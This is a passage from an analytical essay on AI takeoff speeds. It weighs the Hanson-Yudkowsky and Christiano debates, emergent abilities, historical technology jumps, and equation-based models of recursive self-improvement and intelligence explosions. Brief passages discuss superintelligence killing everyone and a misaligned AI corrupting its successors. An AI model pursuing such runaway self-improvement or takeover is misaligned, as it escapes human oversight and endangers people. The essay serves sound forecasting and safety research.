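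Their evidence that intelligence has thresholds comes from evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but they have the same main parts and no extra "engineering" module. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have reached the moon.

The change from chimpanzees to humans shows that small changes can add up to an enormous difference, but it is only one case. People also needed language and much accumulated knowledge to get to the moon. AI had some of this knowledge from the start, so Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gaining language or science may not be a threshold for AI as it was for people. They also estimate that OpenAI's GPT models became about a thousand times larger in four years, which is five quadruplings, yet the length of the tasks that AI could complete rose along a fairly smooth curve. A fourfold increase in size, like that from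 chimpanzee to human brains, is evidently not enough by itself to cause a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that something else may be missing, perhaps long-term memory, and that AI could take off once it has that ability. This resembles the weak-link argument, in which one ability holds back all the rest.

### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

In the 100-day project, the speedup rises sharply as AI takes over the last tasks, but the number of days falls in a straight line, by just under one day for every percentage point automated. Both measures are valid. A customer who wanted one project would hardly notice the last percentage point, but a company that ran such projects back to back could complete 365 a year instead of about 180.

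Ord gives another example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, but they could also use the percentage of correct answers. The table below shows both measures for an AI doing a long series of steps, along with its chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

| Steps done correctly | Average steps per failure | Chance of ten correct in a row |
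|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 5 | 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 95% | 20 | 60% |
| 99% | 100 | 90% |
| 100% | No failures | 100% |

Suppose an AI's accuracy per step starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. The average number of steps per failure starts at 10, doubles in the first five months, reaches 100 after nine and becomes infinite after ten. A plot of that number alone would show an explosion, even though accuracy rose steadily until the AI stopped making mistakes on these particular steps. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured.

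He thinks the warning applies to the time horizon, METR's widely used measure of the longest tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. This measure behaves somewhat like time between failures. Even an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The AI might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at creative work.

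A scale can also make fast growth look slow. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. AI Impacts avoids part of this problem by measuring a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. Changing the scale doesn't affect this measure if one converts the past trend too. But the method doesn't help with a test on which every earlier model scored zero, because there is no trend to extend.

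That situation was central to a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones did far better. They called such abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

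Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One of these gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right, which has the effect shown in the last column of the table. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score on ten-digit answers rises from almost zero to 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image-recognition systems by choosing a suitable scoring method.

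Later work supported parts of both positions. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, and then began to improve. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit, so not every threshold was caused by the scoring. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be forecast from weaker models.

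Schaeffer and colleagues were largely right about forecasting, because someone who tracks accuracy on each digit can often predict the rise. But the practical jump is still real. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one to use when deciding whether to trust AI with the job. To predict a sudden effect, researchers need to measure the separate abilities behind it and know how the result depends on them.

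### Is the intelligence explosion the wrong thing to worry about?

If ordinary progress can have abrupt effects, it may be a mistake to organise the safety debate around an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about this event. People argue about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. Smith is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion.

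This view has considerable merit. Jones's superhuman hacker could do great damage without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are far more pessimistic than most, think an explosion is fairly likely, but their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Debating only whether an explosion is coming could leave people unprepared for dangers that could arise without one.

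The best reply is that an explosion would make the same dangers harder to manage. Ord argues that self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and public deliberation. Larger jumps between releases would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months would become a much wider gap in ability, and a single AI with bad goals might corrupt all its successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider which problems people could leave for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve. Some problems would arise before it existed, and some opportunities to act would have closed by then.

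These replies show that speed matters, but not that the debate should centre on an explosion, because most of them would apply to any large acceleration. Ord gives the example of a tenfold speedup of AI research that never increases further. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, without an explosion.

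## What could make AI leap far beyond its past trend?

Steady progress can have sudden effects, but AI's abilities could also jump. The best-known way this might happen is AI that improves AI. Researchers might also find an insight that makes existing computers far more productive, or a method that can use resources nobody could use before. Or they might copy a mind that already works.

### A missing insight

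A better method can do far more with the same hardware. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. A good sorting method needs about 20 million, which makes the job 25,000 times faster. In Davidson's model, a single insight that made AI hardware 10,000 times as productive would be enough to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

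Whether any such insight remains to be found was central to a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and a transcript of their 2011 live debate. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to drive what he called "FOOM", in which one AI becomes far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary of his own position, Hanson identified a more basic question: how "chunky" are the undiscovered insights into thinking in general? A team that finds one could leave everyone else behind if a few very powerful insights remain, but this is much less likely if progress depends on thousands of small ones.

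Hanson thought large insights were rare, because studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements. One of his examples is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key ideas are not enough without many small ones from a large community of builders and users.

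Yudkowsky argued that the systematic errors in human reasoning suggest much better designs for minds are possible. Hanson replied that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that broad ability comes mainly from knowing a lot. Today's language models are evidence for Hanson's view that knowledge is important, since they learn from enormous amounts of text. But they also show that one fairly simple design can learn about almost any subject, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

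*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which maps the arguments about AI risk, assumes that the remaining breakthroughs are of similar size, so the last one would be a large step only if few remain. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four that were still needed, including cumulative learning and a better understanding of language. If four equal breakthroughs covered Davidson's 10,000-fold distance, each would raise effective compute tenfold. Genewein and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenfold increase is only about a year of progress at the recent rate.

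The calculation would be misleading if the earlier insights didn't work until the last one was found, as a watch doesn't run until its last gear is in place. AI would then have a weak link of the kind described earlier, and fixing it could produce a much larger jump. A related idea is that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts finds this a weak reason to expect a leap, because people have invented many simple things and leaps have still been rare.

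### Resources that pile up before anyone can use them

An overhang is a stock of computing power or data that accumulates before researchers have a method that can use it. If they then find one, they don't have to wait for new chips.

AI could leap ahead partly because training a system usually takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose a company trains a system for 100 days on an entire data centre, and one copy needs a hundred-thousandth of that data centre to run. On day 101, the company can run 100,000 copies. If no earlier system could do the work, this is like hiring 100,000 people overnight.

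AI Impacts replies that a slightly worse system will normally already be running in large numbers, so the new copies would replace 100,000 others that were nearly as good. Most software spreads this way, and it rarely causes a leap. The reply seems right, and it means that an overhang can magnify a jump in ability but is unlikely to create one.

An overhang also matters less if developers can only use it up slowly. People had been putting text online for decades before language models could learn much from it. But learning from more text required larger models and more computing power, so developers used the text over several generations of models. A new method would cause a leap only if it could use most of the overhang at once.

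### Copying a finished design

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. Engineers would not need to understand how the brain thinks, as long as they copied the relevant parts accurately. *Discontinuous paths* compares this to stealing a technology. Suppose an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked room nearby. Our lock-picking tools might improve slowly for years without giving us any nanotechnology, and then one more small improvement would give us all of it.

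Emulation is also the clearest example of a project with a missing gear. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that an emulation 99% of the way to working would presumably provide far less than 99% of a working one's abilities.

The first emulation would only be about as able as the person scanned, so the leap would be to human level rather than to superintelligence. Copying the emulation could extend the leap. In the debate book, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a project with thousands of employees that succeeds in emulating some of its own engineers. A government could let the project use a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at normal human speed. This would enormously increase the workforce even before any improvement to the software. The copies could then improve the software, starting a feedback loop.

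How abruptly brain emulation would change things depends on which part of the technology comes last. If scanning is the last obstacle, computers may already be cheap enough to run many emulations once it is solved, and the change could be abrupt. If computing power is the last obstacle, the first emulations would be slow and expensive, and their numbers would grow only as hardware became cheaper. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other human-level AI, but machine learning has advanced much faster than emulation since 2008, so emulation now looks like an unlikely route to the first AGI.

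### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that a modest change can produce a leap is the human brain, which is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with much less dramatic results. It also scales the timeline of evolution to the history of AI since the mid-1950s. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, after almost 500 million years of animal evolution, so the time since the split would correspond to about one year of AI history, although the comparison is admittedly forced.

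Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technological ability. A chimpanzee that is slightly better at designing tools or passing on knowledge gains little from it, so there may have been simple changes to chimpanzee brains that would have greatly improved these skills but did not spread. These skills could improve quickly once they helped our ancestors survive and have children. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will probably find it early, before a large gap builds up between what their systems do and what they easily could do.

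Yudkowsky answered that a different goal doesn't explain why human intelligence is so general. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but the same kind of brain can design a nuclear power station. He took this as a sign that a small change in design can improve many abilities at once, and thought AI researchers might come across such a change too.

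Hanson doubts that people needed a much better brain design. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he argues that our main advantage was culture, which let people build on what others had learned, but that culture brings little benefit until it has enough support. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example in *continuing the takeoffs debate*. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty, so a small improvement in copying lets a group preserve much more knowledge. AI is unlikely to repeat this jump, because language models already learn from a vast written culture.

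Ngo also questions both halves of Christiano's reply. He gives a 50% chance that animals could easily have become much better at culture if evolution had selected for it. He gives a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, because researchers may spend years looking in the wrong direction while computing power grows. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that even a clumsy search should produce fairly continuous progress if people keep choosing the most useful systems, whereas evolution never selected for culture.

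Christiano's reply is strong enough that human evolution should count only as weak evidence for a leap in AI, though it does show that such a leap is possible. As for competition, Christiano argued in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky that surprises such as AlphaGo happened because too few people were working on the problem, and he expected fewer surprises once investment reached hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Investment has now reached that scale. It pays for many more researchers, who should find improvements sooner, but it also pays for vast amounts of hardware, which makes the overhang larger if an important insight is still missing.

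The two men also bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave slightly higher odds of an early win. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025. This counts a little in Yudkowsky's favour, but it is better evidence of fast progress than of a leap.

### How often other technologies have leapt

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for leaps in the history of technology. The researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They chose measures with usable historical data, ending up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. They counted how many years ahead of the previous trend each new data point was, then judged whether that trend was clear enough for the jump to be convincing.

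Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve had a jump of at least a hundred years that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Four of the ten appear below, with the results of measuring them differently.

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump | Result with another measure or trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 years | No clear progress in explosive energy per dollar |
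| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 years | No ten-year jump in data capacity multiplied by distance |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years | No ten-year jump in aircraft speed until 1956 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size, assuming linear or exponential growth | About 400 years | 11 to 13 years, assuming growth was already accelerating towards a limit in time |

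Nuclear weapons are a strong example of a sudden jump. Explosives had become only about four times as powerful for their weight in a thousand years, and then nuclear weapons multiplied that power by more than two thousand. The telegraph is a more ambiguous example. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

The history of flight shows how steady progress can produce a leap. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, a speed the fastest ocean liners reached around 1909. If the plane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes didn't have the range to cross until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships. Intercontinental missiles caused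 a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks people could have predicted by watching rockets improve.

High-temperature superconductors are a better example of a missing insight. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers unexpectedly found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. The next year, a related material worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. Progress then continued at 5.7 kelvin a year. This is at least one good precedent for Ngo's worry that a whole field can look in the wrong direction.

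Faster progress after a jump seems to be common. Grace noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. This was a quick observation rather than a careful test, but it suggests a leap in AI might be the start of a faster trend.

### What base rate does the history support?

In one study, the average trend had a large, clear jump in about 0.1% of years, which implies about a 1% chance of one in a decade. But about 1.4% of new data points in the study were large, clear jumps. If AI developers release a new model every six months and each release counts as a data point, that rate implies about a 25% chance over a decade. Neither rate is obviously the right one for AI. Long stretches of slow history pull the yearly rate down, while AI developers produce new results far more often than pyramid builders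 did.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and describes its results as a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found plausible big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of them as large and clear, which would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. One reader replied that even 8% might be too high.

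How often a trend jumps also depends on what it measures. Grace found that trends tracking a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, including less clear ones, while other trends averaged 0.7. Features were also more prone to jumps than measures of what people mainly wanted from the technology. This supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are trying hard to improve something. Scores on an obscure AI test might therefore jump more often than AI's overall usefulness.

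Measuring jumps in years of past progress may be the biggest problem with applying this history to AI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a ten-year jump is a ten-billion-fold gain in one step. The 10,000-fold gap in Davidson's model, between AI automating a fifth of cognitive tasks and automating all of them, equals only four years of progress. A single insight could therefore close that gap without counting as a substantial discontinuity. The history is good evidence that hundred-year jumps are rare, but much weaker evidence against a four-year jump in AI.

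### Were AI's own breakthroughs leaps?

AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI, computer chess and image recognition, and found no ten-year jump in either. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend, but there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

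AlphaGo is a stronger candidate. Yudkowsky often cites it, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also describes it as a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. The writer Gwern Branwen adds that progress with the older search methods had stalled. Christiano attributes the jump to how few people had been working on Go. He may well be right, but that doesn't change the size of the jump.

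Transformers, introduced in 2017, would count as a ten-year leap only if they had immediately matched what older methods would have achieved by 2027. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, GPT models, which are transformers, mostly continued the earlier trend. Gwern objected that a trend doesn't continue by itself. Each method tends to improve slowly, then quickly, then level off, so someone has to find the next method before the old one stops improving. A breakthrough can therefore be essential to progress without causing a jump in the trend. Gwern also doubted that the prediction score was the right measure, because nobody could use it to predict when a model would become useful.

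Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed in late 2024. Their gains depend heavily on the task. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, improved greatly in mathematics but only slightly in vision. Reasoning models would be a ten-year leap only if they matched what ordinary language models would have achieved by 2034. That seems unlikely even in mathematics, where models were already improving quickly. A leap of one or two years is more plausible, and at the recent rate of progress it would equal a tenfold to hundredfold gain in effective compute.

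## Could AI that improves AI turn a gradual ascent into a sudden one?

Human researchers invented transformers and reasoning models. If AI takes over that research, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress could keep accelerating even if no single discovery is very large. How much progress accelerates depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next and how long each round takes.

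### One round of self-improvement

Suppose an AI company has just finished a new model. Its researchers ask the model to suggest changes to the training data, the design or the training method, and to write code to test them. They try the ideas on small models and combine those that work in the next full-sized model, which takes weeks or months to train. When it is ready, it takes over its predecessor's share of the research, and the next round begins. The new model might be more capable, cheaper to run or finished sooner, and any of these can speed up the next round.

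Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI's share of the company's work has grown. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote code and documents themselves. Chatbots then began to supply short pieces of code, which people copied into their editors, and from 2025 AI agents wrote and edited whole files. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May. The round as a whole has sped up much less than the coding, because the tasks that people still do limit its pace.

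Other feedback loops run at the same time but at very different speeds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord notes that an AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better way to train the next model takes months. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

### How growth can feed on itself

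Models of self-improvement often use a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly the AI's present ability affects the speed of further progress. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If r is above 1, an AI that is twice as able improves more than twice as fast.

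The equation implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table below, the first doubling always takes one year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 23 years | 75 years | Doublings keep getting slower |
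| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | One doubling a year |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years | A becomes infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | Just under 2 years | A becomes infinite after 2 years |

In the last two rows, the curve rises without limit as it approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to become infinitely capable. The claim is that the equation might fit a large part of the climb before something stops it, as exponential growth fits bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

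### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models start from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by 29%, given the same researchers.

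With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is always below 1, so growth slows down. But if AI does the research, better AI also means more researchers. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power available to run it. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

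dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent r is therefore 1 + λ − β. With the values above, handing the research to AI raises r from 0.5 to 1.1. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) also use the letter r, but their r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In Jones's notation this is λ/β. It appears in the table as "returns to research" to avoid confusion.

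| λ | β | Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β | Returns to research, λ/β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Growth accelerates |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Growth stays exponential |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Growth slows down |

The returns and the growth exponent pass 1 at the same point, but the same returns can give different growth exponents. A λ of 0.12 and a β of 0.1 would also give returns of 1.2, but a growth exponent of only 1.02. Each doubling would then take about 1% less time than the last, compared with 7% less in the first row.

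This model describes a growing number of equally capable researchers, so Ord says it is really about a labour explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to make itself more intelligent.

### Why the length of a round matters

The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain speeds up the work immediately, but a new AI can't help with research until it exists. Ord compares this to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are too short to matter in a concert hall, but one step of AI development can take months.

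Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote.

For a singularity, the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and A must grow without limit over those rounds. It isn't enough for the generation times to approach zero. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5, and the total grows without limit. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit within two years.

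Ord uses two extreme cases to show how much depends on how fast the generation times shrink. In the first, they shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. Only the second case has a singularity.

This is correct, but a singularity is a poor guide to danger, and people would have far more reason to fear the first case than the second. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, A in the first case has about 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. In the second case, A reaches only about 70 after fifty years, and the singularity comes after a century.

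The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave a more realistic example in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. If AI took over the research behind this trend, the first doubling would take two years, but the AI researchers would then run twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would become infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later noticed that speed could become infinite in a finite time without growing exponentially. It would be enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first.

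But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to produce and install new chips. The table counts only completed doublings.

| Years since AI took over | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum | Speed at the human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times | 2 times |
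| 4 | Infinite | 32 times | 4 times |
| 5 | | 512 times | 4 times |
| 6 | | 8,192 times | 8 times |

The three-month minimum removes the singularity. Growth becomes exponential again, but it is now 16-fold a year instead of about 1.4-fold. Human researchers would have needed 26 years to get as far as the AI researchers do in six.

### Why a few years of data can't settle the question

Ord argues that measuring r over the next few years can't show whether an explosion will happen without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether growth has a singularity depends on the whole curve, including parts that nobody has observed yet. Returns that are high today could fall later, and low returns could rise once AI takes over one more kind of work. The same problem applies to generation times, which might keep shrinking or stop at some minimum.

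If a measure of AI's ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, it will be about 310 times its starting value after a year. This pattern never leads to a singularity, even though a steadily rising growth rate always does in the simple equation.

Even if the simple equation were right, researchers would have trouble telling whether r was above or below the threshold. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eleven months when r is 1.1 and about thirteen when r is 0.9. Measures of AI's ability are too rough to show such a small difference reliably. Yet ten doublings take about 7.5 years in the first case and 14 in the second, and only the first case leads to a singularity.

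Measured returns above 1 are still some evidence that an explosion is coming, and returns below 1 are some evidence against it. Ord also recommends checking whether returns are rising or falling, and how far and how fast companies can shorten their generation times.

### Is AI research close to the threshold?

The most detailed recent attempt to apply such a model to data is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed fixed.

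Tadepalli argues that the standard equation is flawed because it counts only the total amount of research labour. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough weak AIs could replace a strong one. Both are hard to believe, so Tadepalli splits research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

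An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks with the same computing power, so each task gets less of it. The number of automated researchers never grows, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

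For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return that must be above 1. The efficiency return is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research labour. The capability return is harder to calculate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and uses METR's time horizon as that length. The calculations use six inputs.

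| Input | Central estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5 times a year | Mainly the falling amount of computation needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions |
| Growth in research labour | 2.4 times a year | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| Growth in the time horizon | One doubling every 131 days | METR's tests since 2023 |
| Share of that growth due to better software | 46% | An earlier study of what drives time horizons |
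| Share of the remaining human work that each doubling automates | 60% | The time people needed for 96 of METR's tasks |
| How easily more of one research task makes up for less of another | 0.61, where 0 means not at all | Economic models of AI and growth |

The central estimates satisfy both conditions. The capability return is about 3.5, well above the threshold. The efficiency return is only 1.07, so doubling the total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to keep the loop going.

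All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The capability condition held in 85% of them and the efficiency condition in 56%. Both held in 49%, and these were the simulations that produced an explosion. In another 37%, the capability condition held but efficiency improved too slowly.

Tadepalli says explicitly that the 49% figure is not a probability. It mostly reflects uncertainty about one number, the growth in efficiency, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. Other estimates of the returns to research also fall on both sides of the threshold, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

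The model may overstate how easily an explosion could happen. A task's length is a doubtful measure of its difficulty for AI, which can solve famous mathematical problems but still miscount coffee mugs. If AI can't do some short but essential research task, such as judging which question is worth asking, a longer time horizon won't help. The efficiency return is also calculated as if staff growth produced all past gains, although the companies' computing power was growing too. If some of the gains came from running more experiments, extra researchers alone would achieve less. The model also runs in continuous time. If each generation took some minimum time, its explosions would become very fast exponential growth.

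Two other assessments are less favourable to an explosion, at least for now. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a chain of effects and multiplies their strengths. For example, suppose that a 10% better AI raises research output by 5%, and that this makes the next AI 4% better. Each round then passes on 40% of its gain to the next, so the original 10% grows to about 17% before the effect dies out. To sustain itself, a loop has to pass on at least 100%. By Wu's rough calculation, today's loops fall short of this but appear to be getting stronger.

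Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This implies that each round of improvement currently passes only about 10% to 20% of its gain on to the next, so the loop would add a total of roughly 11% to 25% to any improvement that came from elsewhere. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

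These results conflict less than they seem to. Tadepalli considers the long run, as AI takes over nearly all the research. Wu calculates the effect today, when people still do a large part of it and a better AI therefore adds less. The feedback loop could be far too weak to cause an explosion now and become strong enough once AI can do most of the remaining tasks. The low estimates are good evidence that an explosion has not started, but weaker evidence that one can't happen later.

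### What could hold the loop back

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If a company's chips can run only 100 large experiments a month, adding a million AI researchers won't raise that limit, though they could choose better experiments or design smaller ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Their two models gave conflicting answers, ranging from labour largely replacing computing power to research needing both in fixed proportions. If the proportions are fixed, a huge number of AI researchers would soon run out of useful work.

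More efficient software would ease this limit, because the same chips could run more experiments. It would help least with ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest models, since testing them means training a model of nearly full size.

Training also sets a minimum length for each round. Suppose a round consists of nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the round shrinks from twelve months to 3.9. Even infinitely fast research would leave the three months of training, so there could be at most four times as many rounds a year. AI could find ways to shorten training too, but Ord expects this to reach a limit. He also doesn't think the very short loops avoid this limit, because an AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements if the model inside it stayed the same.

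The equations already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as β. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, adds that friction and repetition increase as a company puts more agents and computing power on a problem. In Jones's equation, this means a lower λ. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would move the loop from the top row of the earlier table, where growth accelerates, to the bottom row, where it slows down.

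This objection may be stronger for AI than for people, because copies of one model have the same blind spots. But the copies could share results almost instantly, which might reduce duplication.

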